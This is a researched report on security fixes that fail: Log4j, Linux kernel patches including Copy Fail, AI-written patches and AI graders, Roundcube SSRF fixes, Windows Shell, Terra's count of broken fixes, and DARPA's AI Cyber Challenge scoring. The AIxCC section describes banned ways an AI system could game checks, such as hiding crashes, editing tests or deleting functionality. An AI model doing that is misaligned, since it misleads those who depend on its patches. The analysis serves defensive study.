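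Suppose that 20 on/off settings affect how Log4j builds a log line, and that a user's text can enter in three places. Testing every combination would take about 3.1 million runs (2^20 × 3). But one unusual setting was enough to expose this gap, so testers could have tried the default and then changed one setting at a time, which would take only 63 runs (21 × 3). A computer could probably do those runs in minutes. Writing the tests might take a day, mostly spent deciding which settings matter.

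The maintainers had some time to test the fix. They added it to the code on 5 December, and the flaw became widely known on 9 December. Testing during those four days need not have delayed the release. After 9 December, an extra day of testing would have left users exposed to active attacks.

These tests would not have exposed the faulty address check, because finding that fault required someone to compare how two parts of Java read an address. Apache's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security tests would also have missed the original flaw, although an extensive code audit might have found it. The layout gap was easier to find because the proof of concept had already shown what kind of text was dangerous.

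More recent Log4j fixes have had similar gaps. In CVE-2025-68161, Log4j failed to check that an encrypted connection led to the intended server. Administrators could request this check through a system property or the configuration file. Version 2.25.3 made only the system property work, and Log4j kept ignoring the setting in the file until 2.25.4. The researcher who reported the original flaw also reported this gap, as did six others independently. Testing both ways of requesting the check would have exposed the gap. Apache acknowledges the incomplete fix in one entry on its security page, but the entry for the original flaw still describes 2.25.3 as a full fix.

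Version 2.25.4 contained another incomplete fix. The maintainers corrected how one part of Log4j writes special numbers, such as infinity, in the common data format JSON. They missed another part that did the same job, and corrected it in 2.25.5 and 2.26.1.

### Should Apache have waited?

The case for releasing 2.15.0 quickly is that the original attack worked against ordinary configurations and required no account or password. The new version stopped the attack in those configurations. The remaining gap affected only some users, and the next release came three days later. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare, which filters internet traffic, was seeing 400 exploit attempts per second. That rate would produce about 104 million attempts in three days. Many attempts were researchers' scans, but Akamai, which also filters traffic, traced about 57% of the activity it saw in the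 first week to known malicious sources.

The argument against releasing a partial fix is that everyone has to repeat the work of patching. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4j, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that this kind of work delayed responses to other vulnerabilities. The board also blamed the series of new flaws for confusion and "patching fatigue". The low initial severity rating of CVE-2021-45046 added to the problem, because any company that used it to decide whether 2.16.0 could wait was relying on a serious underestimate.

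Apache's emergency advice was incomplete too. Apache told people who couldn't upgrade that they could turn off message lookups with a setting. It later withdrew this advice because the setting didn't block attacks through the layout or cover every way of logging a message.

Releasing the first fix quickly still seems right, since attackers already knew about the flaw and waiting would have left nearly everyone exposed. The case for speed would be weaker for a flaw that was still secret, because a partial fix can show attackers where to look. It's hard to measure how much the early release helped. The panel learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but many organisations didn't record or report attacks.

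A faster fix could have been at least as complete. If the maintainers had switched JNDI off by default in 2.15.0, the layout gap would not have let attackers run code in a default installation of Log4j or in one where only the layout was unusual. That would probably have been simpler than writing limits on protocols, servers and data types. But programs that relied on JNDI would have stopped working properly, and some companies might have put off the upgrade for that reason.

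In the 2.15.0 announcement, Apache offered a crude workaround for people who couldn't upgrade, which was to delete the part of Log4j that performs JNDI lookups. Apache kept recommending this after withdrawing the other workarounds, though it warned that deletion didn't stop other misuse of lookups. It made an exception for 2.16.0, presumably because of a problem that Danny Brugman reported. In that version, deleting the JNDI part also broke the lookups in configuration files, so programs could write their logs to the wrong place. Brugman argued that new fixes should remain compatible with the workarounds Apache had recommended.

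## The Linux kernel: accepted patches that turned out to be wrong

So many people examined Log4j in December 2021 that they found the gap in its first fix within days. Most fixes get far less attention, and a mistake in one can stay in the code for years. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone, have twice had to re-examine patches they had already accepted. In 2021 they re-read several hundred patches from one university. In 2026 they corrected an error in the official fix for a serious vulnerability. According to one critic, two AI models made the same error in about a third of the patches they wrote for that vulnerability.

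### Re-reading 435 commits

A maintainer reviews each kernel patch before it becomes a commit, which is a recorded change to the code. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted a few deliberately flawed patches to test this review process. People at the university had also sent roughly 400 ordinary bug fixes since 2018, mostly for research papers on finding bugs. When more poor patches arrived from the university in April 2021, many developers assumed they were another trick. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, asked his colleagues to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all the earlier ones.

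The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, published the results about two weeks later. Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, sort the commits like this:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Marked as wrong and still in need of a fix | 39 |
| Wrong, but other developers had already fixed or removed them | 25 |
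| No longer relevant, because the code had left the kernel | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problem | 9 |
| Wrong, and removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

One of the 39 was valid, but the maintainers removed it because it came from the experiment and carried a false author name, which kernel rules don't allow. The other 38, plus the 25 and the 1, make 64 wrong commits, or about 15% of the 414 that remain after excluding the irrelevant and older commits.

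As far as anyone knows, the 64 faulty patches that passed kernel review were all honest attempts to fix something. Mason and colleagues report that reviewers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch from the experiment, and conclude that review "worked as intended" against malicious patches. But the experiment involved only a handful of patches, so it can't show that maintainers are better at catching sabotage than mistakes.

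Many of the Minnesota patches dealt with reference counts. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. If a function fails to lower the count, the memory is never freed. If it lowers the count once too often, the kernel can free memory that is still in use, which is usually worse. A programmer who tries to fix the first error but lowers the count in the wrong place can therefore turn a small waste of memory into a serious flaw. These errors are easy to overlook because they often occur only after another operation fails, in code that rarely runs.

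Other developers had found only 25 of the 64 wrong commits, or about 39%, by using the kernel or working on it. In September 2020, for example, Jean Delvare restored the correct count in a graphics driver after one of the reference-count fixes. Nearly all the rest were found because Kroah-Hartman made people reread them.

Allowing for overlap, Li and Paxson's estimates put incomplete and harmful fixes at about 11% of all security fixes, but that includes only faults somebody had already noticed. In the Minnesota commits, counting only the faults already noticed would have given about 6% (25 of 414), while a full re-reading gave 15%. If security fixes are similar, the true share of faulty ones could be well above 11%.

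The Minnesota patches may not be typical. Most fixed small bugs that nobody had exploited, and they came from outsiders working on dozens of unfamiliar drivers. Regular kernel developers might do better. But an outsider who sends many small patches to unfamiliar code is a fairly good model for an AI agent.

The re-reading may have missed errors too. Mason and colleagues label the good commits "apparently correct" in their key, which seems the right level of confidence. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted the findings but added that the board had overlooked a visiting student who sent four more patches from a different email address.

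The review took a lot of work. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer, explained the procedure in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Kroah-Hartman prepared changes that would undo the university's commits, and developers reviewed each one. He left valid commits in place and undid the wrong ones, adding a correct fix for the original bug where necessary. Another commenter counted 85 reviewers in the board's acknowledgements, or about five commits per person. Few projects could find 85 qualified people for two weeks, and no project could do it for every batch of patches.

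### Copy Fail and its official fix

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw in kernel code that performs encryption for ordinary programs. This code once read its input from one area of memory and wrote the result to another. In version 4.14, released in 2017, a developer changed it to work "in place", using the same area for both. According to a message on Openwall, this change let a user alter the kernel's cached copy of a file they had permission only to read. If that file was a program that runs with administrator rights, the user might gain those rights. The flaw is a "local" privilege escalation because the attacker first needs an account on the machine. Its severity score is 7.8 out of 10.

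The maintainers wrote a fix before the vulnerability was publicly disclosed on 29 April 2026. Their commit, a664bf3d, mostly reverts an earlier change, so the code again uses separate areas of memory. In the commit message, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2026-31431 Detail*, the maintainers explain that working in place had made the code more complicated and brought no benefit.

The fix reached some Linux users later than others. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 kernel* (2026) dates from 22 April, a week before the disclosure. According to a comment there, all current branches of Fedora, a version of Linux, already had a fixed kernel by 30 April. But kernels older than 6.18 were still vulnerable, as a post on oss-sec, a security mailing list, pointed out. The kernel developers released fixes for several of those versions on 30 April.

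By then the fix involved more than one commit. AlmaLinux, another version of Linux, combined ten kernel commits in one of its patches for Copy Fail, including a664bf3d's counterpart. Another of the ten makes the kernel reject certain inputs that are too short. AlmaLinux's title for the update, *Update CVE-2026-31431 patch to include more upstream commits*, shows that its patch had started with fewer.

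Some kernel developers wanted to go further. In a message on Openwall about a week after the disclosure, Eric Biggers wrote that the maintainer of the encryption interface had agreed to mark it as deprecated, which discourages new programs from using it. Biggers had also proposed removing a feature that lets the interface use a program's data without copying it first, a change that would have prevented Copy Fail. Switching off the whole interface would be safer still, but according to the same discussion, general-purpose versions of Linux can't easily do that because some programs need it, including one that manages wireless connections.

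flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post about an AI experiment on Copy Fail, reports that the official fix, a664bf3d, also contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected one commit later in 31d00156.

An off-by-one error is a limit or count that is wrong by one. In the first section's buffer example, the longest safe name has 15 characters. A check that rejects only names longer than 16 characters has an off-by-one error, because a 16-character name fills the whole buffer and the end marker goes one byte past it.

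The Copy Fail error may have come back with the old code. A revert restores the earlier code along with any mistakes in it, so a maintainer can't assume that a revert is safe just because the old version ran for years.

### The same error in 248 AI-written patches

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for Copy Fail and five other recent flaws. The researchers barred the models from seeing the official fixes and excluded attempts in which a model seemed to have looked one up. Both models then graded every patch against the official fix.

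According to flyingpenguin, the paper gives these figures for Copy Fail:

| Model | Patches | Patches with the off-by-one error | Errors the graders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 400 | 129 (32%) | 14 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 383 | 119 (31%) | 10 (8%) |
| Both | 783 | 248 (32%) | 24 (10%) |

The graders therefore missed 224 of the 248. Flyingpenguin is hostile to 1Password and accuses it of publishing disinformation, but takes the counts from 1Password's own paper and treats the 248 as one of its sound results. The researchers found those patches by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected kernel code, so the count doesn't depend on the AI graders. 1Password has also released all the patches, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

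The 32% is a share of the 783 attempts in the table, but 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) says that each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, or 1,080 in total for Copy Fail. The others may be attempts that the researchers excluded for looking up the official fix, or patches that never rewrote the function in question. The 248 are about 23% of all 1,080 attempts.

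The study's conditions were also unusual. According to a review cited in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), some of the prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests. A model with accurate information and permission to run tests might make the error less often.

Still, the two models' rates are almost identical, which suggests that the cause lies more in the kernel code than in either model. Both models may have tended to return to the older design, as the maintainers did, and reintroduced its error. The right limit may also be hard to see in that function. Either way, the AI patches and the official fix went wrong in the same place, so comparing the patches with the fix was a poor way to find the error.

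### What a wrong reference patch does to a grader

Suppose the reference patch for the buffer example has the off-by-one error and rejects only names above 16 characters. A grader compares three new patches with it:

| Patch rejects | 15 characters | 16 characters | 17 characters | Behaves like the reference | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lengths above 32 | stored | overflows | overflows | no | no |
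| lengths above 16 | stored | overflows | rejected | yes | no |
| lengths above 15 | stored | rejected | rejected | no | yes |

The grader correctly fails the first patch, but it passes the second, which has the same flaw as the reference, and fails the third, the only correct one. A grader with a flawed reference can still catch many bad patches, but it passes any patch that copies the flaw and may fail one that avoids it.

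According to flyingpenguin, this happened with Copy Fail. The graders received a664bf3d without the later correction, so a patch that repeated the kernel's error matched the official answer. Mierczuk and colleagues reported that 4.5% of the patches they graded, or roughly 270 of 6,080, added a new vulnerability. If all 224 missed patches also belonged in that group, the share would be about 8%.

AI graders might have missed most of these errors even with a correct reference, though, since an off-by-one error can be a single character in a long patch. flyingpenguin reports that the study's automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. To separate the two causes, researchers could grade the same 248 patches again with the corrected fix as the reference. The flawed reference was the main problem if the graders then caught most of the errors, and the graders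 were if they still caught about 10%. The experiment would be cheap, since writing and validating a patch cost less than $3 on average in the original study.

Tests checked against a flawed fix can miss the same flaw. *cve bench*, by giovannigatti, describes a benchmark of 20 vulnerabilities that measures how well AI models fix them. Many of the official fixes came with no tests, so the developer had an AI model write them from the advisory, the original code and the fix. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. This is a sensible way to remove broken tests, but if the official fix is flawed, it also removes every test that would reveal the flaw. In the buffer example, a test with a 16-character name would fail on the official fix, and the developer would discard it as a bad test.

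Reference patches are probably wrong often enough to matter even in small studies. Li and Paxson's figures and the Minnesota review suggest that 11% to 15% of accepted fixes have something wrong with them. At those rates, if the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of six reference patches is wrong is between about 50% (1 − 0.89⁶) and 62% (1 − 0.85⁶). Mierczuk and colleagues used six vulnerabilities, so an error in one of their references is unsurprising. In a benchmark with 100 vulnerabilities, 11 to 15 of the references would be wrong on average.

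An official fix is still good evidence of what a correct patch looks like. Its developers usually know the code well, and most official fixes are right. But an official fix isn't proof, so a grader who finds a difference between it and a new patch has to work out which is wrong.

### Checking the reference first

The easiest precaution is to look for later corrections. Kernel developers often include a line beginning with "Fixes" that names the commit they are repairing, as in a664bf3d. Mason and colleagues searched for these lines to find repairs to the Minnesota commits, and benchmark makers could do the same for every reference patch. Some corrections don't name the fix they correct, so it's also worth reading the next few changes to the same files, which for Copy Fail would have meant reading one more commit.

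The public record of a vulnerability isn't enough to identify the reference patch. NVD's description of Copy Fail is the revert's commit message, so a researcher who relied on NVD could easily have ended up with a664bf3d alone. AlmaLinux's patch would have been a better starting point, because it shows how many commits the distribution thought it needed.

Waiting also helps, because it gives people time to find mistakes in a fix. But this is hard to combine with testing AI models, because researchers want recent vulnerabilities whose fixes the models won't have seen in training. Mierczuk and colleagues began their work on 20 May 2026 with flaws disclosed between 26 March and 12 May, so even the oldest had been public for only about eight weeks. Li and Paxson's incomplete fixes typically took about six months to be corrected.

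As a compromise, researchers could run the experiment on recent flaws and grade the patches again six months or a year later, after adding any corrections to the references. They would need to keep and publish the patches, as 1Password did. Another option is to check every reference by hand before the experiment starts, as Shen and colleagues did for PatchBench. The Minnesota review gives some idea of the effort. Each reviewer checked about five small commits over two weeks, although the reviewers were volunteers with other work to do.

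## Broken fixes in 2026: Roundcube, Windows Shell and the advisory record

The kernel developers corrected their first fix for Copy Fail one commit later. The developers of Roundcube, an open-source program for reading email in a web browser, needed three more releases to correct one of their own fixes. Each new public record for Roundcube lists the earlier failed fixes. When Microsoft corrected a failed Windows patch the same spring, its new advisory didn't mention the old one. Omissions like this make it hard to count how often fixes fail, and even harder to explain why the count rose sharply in 2026.

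### Roundcube: four fixes for one kind of link

An email can link to a stylesheet, a file that sets fonts and colours, and Roundcube's server can fetch that file for the reader. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35540* (2026), the link could point to a machine on the server's local network. A firewall normally keeps outsiders away from such machines, but the mail server is already behind it, so a stranger could send an email that made the server contact one of those machines. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

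In March the developers blocked links to private addresses, which are reserved for internal networks. Markovic explains in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) that the check missed other ways of writing these addresses, as well as domain names that point to them.

| Release date (2026) | Vulnerability | Fixed in | Days since the previous fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | CVE-2026-35540 | 1.6.14 | – |
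| 24 May | CVE-2026-48843 | 1.6.16 and 1.7.1 | 67 |
| 5 July | CVE-2026-62643 | 1.6.17 and 1.7.2 | 42 |
| 9 August | CVE-2026-75006 | 1.6.18 and 1.7.3 | 35 |

The May record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48843*, attributes the vulnerability to an insufficient fix in March. OSV's *CVE-2026-62643* (2026) describes both earlier fixes as insufficient, and the August record, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75006* (2026), describes all three earlier fixes that way.

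The usual kind of internet address is a 32-bit number that can be written in several ways. People write it as four small numbers separated by dots, but a lot of network software also accepts shorter forms and other number systems. A check that compares text will treat two spellings of the same address as different, even though the network software converts both to the same number and connects to the same machine.

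Domain names can also get past a list of forbidden addresses. To connect to a name such as example.org, a computer first looks up its numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The owner of the name chooses that address and can choose an internal one. The list can't catch this because the link contains the name instead of the address.

Roundcube's *Security updates 1.6.18 and 1.7.3 released* (2026) shows that both kinds of gap remained in August. The developers fixed the handling of two more address ranges, one of which covers about 4.2 million addresses that internet providers use inside their own networks. They also dealt with names from public services that answer a lookup with the address written in the name itself.

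### Blocking spellings or checking the connection

The March fix used a blocklist, but anyone can register a new domain name, so there is no practical limit to what it would have to block. A better approach is to check the IP address after the software has resolved the name, although the timing of that check still matters.

| What the program checks | Unusual spelling | Name that leads to an internal address | Name whose answer changes | Redirect |
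|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the link | missed unless listed | missed unless listed | missed | missed |
| The numeric address, once, before connecting | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| The numeric address of every connection | caught | caught | caught | caught |

The last two columns cover mistakes that Louis Nyffenegger (2026) of PentesterLab, a company that teaches security testing, keeps finding in SSRF fixes. A permitted server can reply with a redirect, an instruction to fetch the file from somewhere else, and many programs never check the new destination. A domain name can also resolve to a public address during the check and to an internal one when the program connects. This resembles the first Log4j fix, where the code that checked an address could interpret it differently from the code that used it.

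Nyffenegger praises a fix in Indico, a program for organising events. Indico stores the address it gets from the directory for the length of one request, so the check and the connection use the same address. Nyffenegger dislikes how complicated the code is but hadn't seen SSRF prevented this way before.

Checking every connection still requires a list of internal address ranges, and connections to any range missing from the list would get through. But the ranges are finite and publicly documented, so this list is much easier to complete than a list of spellings and names. A project could also run the fetching code on a machine that has no access to the internal network, or stop fetching remote stylesheets altogether, which is the safest option but would spoil how some legitimate emails look.

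To test such a fix, a developer could set up a harmless server at an internal address and record whether Roundcube contacts it. This is better than checking whether Roundcube rejects a particular link, because the result doesn't depend on how the link is written. The developer would also need ordinary newsletters to confirm that stylesheets from public servers still load.

Developers sometimes write a blocklist because of how a flaw was reported. Nyffenegger describes a flaw in Vvveb, a program for building websites, whose filter removed forbidden text only once and could leave a forbidden path behind. The person who reported it blamed one special character, and the developer blocked that character. This stopped the original proof of concept, but many other characters had the same effect.

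### Windows Shell: a check that came too late

Windows Shell is the part of Windows that displays files and folders. In December 2025 the group APT28 used a malicious shortcut file to attack targets in Ukraine and several EU countries. iTnews' *Incomplete fix for Fancy Bear exploit opens zero-click hole in Windows* (2026) describes the group as sponsored by the Russian state. The shortcut pointed to a small program on the attackers' server, presented as a Windows Control Panel item. Windows ran the program without checking it with SmartScreen, which screens untrusted programs.

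Akamai detected the exploit in January 2026, and Microsoft patched the flaw in February as CVE-2026-21510. Zero Day Initiative's *The February 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists the flaw as publicly known before the patch and gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

*A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026), by a researcher at Akamai, explains that the patch made Windows check the program with SmartScreen before running it, which stopped the attackers' code. But Windows still contacted the attackers' server before this check, when it looked for an icon to display in the folder holding the shortcut. The user only had to open the folder. Windows then tried to sign in to the server automatically and sent data derived from the user's password. An attacker can use that data to guess the password or to sign in elsewhere.

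Dahan's summary describes the patch both as creating this second flaw and as leaving it in place. The latter fits the technical account better, since Windows must already have contacted the server to load the original program. In this report's terms, the February patch was therefore an incomplete fix, not a weakening.

The result of a PoC test depends on what the tester counts as failure as well as on the input. A tester who replayed the original attack and watched only for the attackers' program would have seen SmartScreen block it and passed the patch. Akamai's researchers noticed while testing that the machine was still signing in to the attackers' server, and a tester who checked for that would have failed the patch.

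Microsoft fixed the remaining flaw in April as CVE-2026-32202. Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) reported at the end of the month that attackers were exploiting it. According to Halting Problems, a threat-analysis site, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities on 28 April and set a deadline of 12 May for fixing it.

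### What an advisory leaves out

Markovic reports that the advisory for CVE-2026-32202 does not mention CVE-2026-21510. Akamai's blog post connects the two. Without it, they would look like separate flaws in the same part of Windows, and a search of Microsoft's advisories for failed fixes would miss the February patch.

Roundcube's records, by contrast, could inflate a count of failed fixes. They identify three (March, May and July), so one mistake in one program could add three to the total. A count based on the records' wording therefore makes projects that admit their failures look worse than vendors that don't.

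Other failed fixes never get a second record. Nyffenegger says reporting a way around someone else's patch rarely gets a CVE number. Some projects also correct a failed fix under the original number. thenote.app's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed* summarises research at the University of Texas at Dallas on 1,646 CVEs with more than one patch, where the first patch can leave the flaw in place.

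The public record may leave out most incomplete fixes. Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025) reports a study of about 8,100 security patches, 15.5% of which needed a later fix. Of the patches that needed one, 84.6% were never publicly disclosed as incomplete. On these figures, someone who relied on disclosures would count only about 2.4% of patches as failures (15.5% × 15.4%).

### Terra Security's count

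In October 2026, Terra Security published *PatchSlop*, a count of this kind. The company sells penetration testing, in which AI agents supervised by humans attack a customer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. It therefore profits if customers believe they must test again after installing a patch. But its researcher Oren Yomtov gives a reasonable motive for the study. He says his team kept finding broken fixes and wanted to know whether its own work was giving it a biased sample.

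Yomtov's team searched every published CVE record and every advisory reviewed by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. The team counted a fix as broken if a later advisory described it as incomplete or open to bypass. Markovic reports that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub that were later reported broken rose about eightfold in 2026, after years at a low, steady rate. Markovic also reports that vulnerabilities on CISA's list had broken fixes about four times as often as other vulnerabilities from the same vendors.

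Antipov (2026), in *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше*, reports that about 0.2% of fixes from 2019 to 2025 were identified as incomplete in a new advisory within 90 days, compared with 2.3% in 2026. Antipov points out that this is about an 11-fold increase, not an eightfold one. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest ratio consistent with these figures is nine (2.25 ÷ 0.25). Terra may have used another baseline for its own multiple, such as only the most recent years.

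Neither Markovic nor Antipov says how many fixes the percentages are based on, but GitHub's output allows a rough guess. Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a newsletter from a company that sells automated fixing, says that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, five times its normal month. At the normal rate, GitHub would publish about 3,700 a year, and 0.2% of those would be seven or eight broken fixes. At May's volume, 2.3% would be about 36 in one month. If these guesses are close, the rise is too large to be chance, but the old rate is based on so few cases that the exact multiple is unreliable.

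Broken fixes are concentrated in certain kinds of flaw. According to Antipov, SSRF is 4.6 times as common among broken fixes as among all CVEs, and prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes properties that many objects in a JavaScript program share, is 11 times as common. Yomtov says this is because developers usually fix both with a list of forbidden inputs, which fits the Roundcube case well. Nyffenegger adds that web frameworks protect developers from most common flaws by default but leave them to write their own defences against SSRF.

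Terra's Linux figures count weakenings, as a share of vulnerabilities rather than of fixes. Antipov reports that 3.2% of the kernel's vulnerabilities came from code that developers had added to fix an earlier vulnerability. The share was about 10% in two parts of the kernel that change often. In one chain, a 2023 change miscounted open files as programs passed them to each other. The fix for the miscount could make the kernel hang, and the next fix was incomplete.

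### Why did the share rise?

Terra's figure is a share of fixes, so it wouldn't rise just because developers released many more fixes in 2026. The newer fixes also didn't have more time to fail, because Terra used the same 90-day window for every fix. The 2026 figure may even be too low, since fixes released after mid-July hadn't had their full 90 days when Terra published.

More people and tools are reading patches. Akamai used an AI tool to analyse Microsoft's February patch. Antipov mentions a September case in which researchers, with AI help, took apart a patch from the network equipment maker MikroTik in an hour. Roundcube's August release note credits seven outside researchers with ten of its eleven security fixes. Also in August, someone found a way around a patch for PaperCut, a print-management product, less than a day after the patch was released.

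*Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a similar experience that a maintainer, Anil Madhavapeddy, had with a web library. Given only a vague hint about where to look, his AI agent found several related flaws and built a working attack in under a minute. About ten minutes after he posted the fix publicly for review, strangers were probing his web server for the same kind of flaw. The timing suggests that somebody's software was reading the fix, but it could be a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly probe for this common type of flaw.

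Faster reading could raise Terra's figure even if the numbers of broken fixes and discovered gaps stayed the same. With Li and Paxson's median delay of about six months, more than half of the corrections would have fallen outside a 90-day window. If people now find the same gaps within weeks, the share inside it would more than double.

Better record-keeping could have the same effect. If the 15.5% in the Netlas article is the true failure rate and has never changed, Terra's figures would mean that before 2026 advisories disclosed about one in 78 failed fixes within 90 days, and that since then they have disclosed about one in seven. Pixee reports that private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 in May, and that requests to GitHub for CVE numbers were close to ten times the previous year's. Some gaps that a developer would once have closed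 quietly may now get their own CVE number and a sentence naming the failed fix.

The same flood of reports also supports a less comfortable explanation, that maintainers are hurrying. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reported that Microsoft issued more than 600 fixes in July 2026, a record at the time. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, put its October total at more than 1,400. By October GitHub was limiting how many vulnerability reports people could send, according to Pixee's *Weekly Security Briefings* (2026). A tired maintainer with a long queue is more likely to block the reported input and move on. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), but that could make this problem worse.

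Terra's fourfold figure doesn't settle whether exploited vulnerabilities have more broken fixes because more people study those patches, as Yomtov thinks. It is sensible to compare exploited flaws with others from the same vendors, so that a few careless companies can't account for the whole difference. But vendors also write patches for exploited flaws under the most time pressure, and haste would produce the same pattern.

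One possible explanation for the jump is AI-written fixes, which the word "slop", a common term for poor AI output, seems to imply. Kobie (2026), in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'*, notes that Terra didn't blame AI directly, but that the jump came in spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced models for security work. That timing fits every explanation here, because the same models can find flaws, read patches, draft advisories and write fixes. There is some reason to suspect AI-written fixes, since Mierczuk and colleagues found that AI models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that many maintainers now use coding agents to confirm and reproduce reported flaws, but this doesn't show who writes the fixes, and advisories don't normally include that information either.

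Terra's data can't separate these four explanations. Closer scrutiny and fuller records seem the most likely main causes, because there were already many broken fixes for people to find and report. Li and Paxson's 7% dates from long before AI models could write patches, and it is far above 0.2% and still well above 2.3%. Haste and AI-written code may have added more broken fixes, but the rise could have happened without either.

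For a fairer comparison, researchers could give the same reviewers, with the same AI tools, random samples of fixes from 2022 and 2026 without telling them which were which. The reviewers would look for gaps in the code and ignore later advisories. Similar failure rates would mean that discovery and reporting had changed. If the 2026 fixes were clearly worse, researchers could compare fixes written in a day with fixes written in a month, and those written by people with those written by AI. For the last comparison, maintainers would need to say which fixes an AI model had written.

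## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: machine-written patches and automatic scoring

Public advisories rarely show whether a person or an AI model wrote a fix, but in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), AI systems wrote every patch. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for vulnerabilities and patched the ones they found. Kim and colleagues explain that a team couldn't intervene once its system was running, even if the system broke down.

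Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Members of three of those teams and of the company that organised the contest later studied it in *SoK*. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored challenges used 24 open-source projects, including Log4j, the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on past flaws, so that the AI models couldn't have seen the fixes in training.

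According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The 68% is a share of all 63, although DARPA describes it as a share of the vulnerabilities found, which would be 80% (43 of 54). DARPA first put the number of planted vulnerabilities at 70, so older accounts give 77% found and 61% patched.

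DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but that is not the cost per patch. In its results slides, AIxCC counts any success as a task, including a working trigger for a flaw or a correct assessment of a bug report. Total spending was about $359,000, which at $152 per task implies roughly 2,400 successes, far more than the number that earned points. Duplicates may explain the gap, since one system sent more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw. The contest counted 99 patches as accurate, so total spending was about $3,600 per accurate patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

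### What a patch had to pass

AIxCC (2025) explains the acceptance rule in its scoring guide for the final. A system could submit a PoC, which the organisers called a "proof of vulnerability", and a patch, or either one alone. The organisers then checked each patch in stages:

1. They applied it to the original source code, without the team's other patches.
2. They built the patched program and its harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code.
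3. They ran the functional tests.
4. After the deadline, they replayed all the known PoCs for the flaw. The patch had to stop every one.
5. They reviewed the patches for quality and for breaches of the rules.

The fourth stage is clearly better than replaying one PoC. The inputs came from all seven teams and the organisers, so a system had to write a patch that would withstand inputs it had never seen. But the check was weaker for flaws that fewer teams found. If only one team found a flaw, the patch was tested only on that team's inputs and the organisers' own.

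The functional tests included the project's public tests and others that the organisers wrote for the contest. Systems may not have had a way to run these tests themselves. They were meant to catch patches that remove a flaw by removing a useful feature. The organisers also banned "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. In their example, a program frees the same piece of memory twice, and a system "fixes" it by deleting every instruction that frees memory. Systems also weren't allowed to change the tests or the harness, or to hide a crash from the sanitizer.

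But a system could keep revising a patch until it passed the hidden tests, without necessarily preserving behaviour that the tests didn't cover. It could check whether each patch had passed, and a patch that built but failed the functional tests didn't reduce the team's accuracy. The organisers allowed this because they wanted to imitate normal development, where programmers revise a change after an automatic test fails.

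### Points and penalties

A correct patch earned up to 6 points and a PoC up to 2, and both values fell by half over the time allowed. The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a system immediately submits a valid PoC and a correct patch, together worth 8 points. If it also submits two patches that don't fix the flaw, r is 2/4, the multiplier is about 0.94 and the system gets 7.5 points. With eight bad patches instead of two, r is 2/10 and the score falls to 4.7. The penalty therefore discouraged submitting many guesses much more than submitting an occasional bad patch.

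| Team | System | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | 37 | 31 (84%) |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | 63 | 20 (32%) |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 (23%) |
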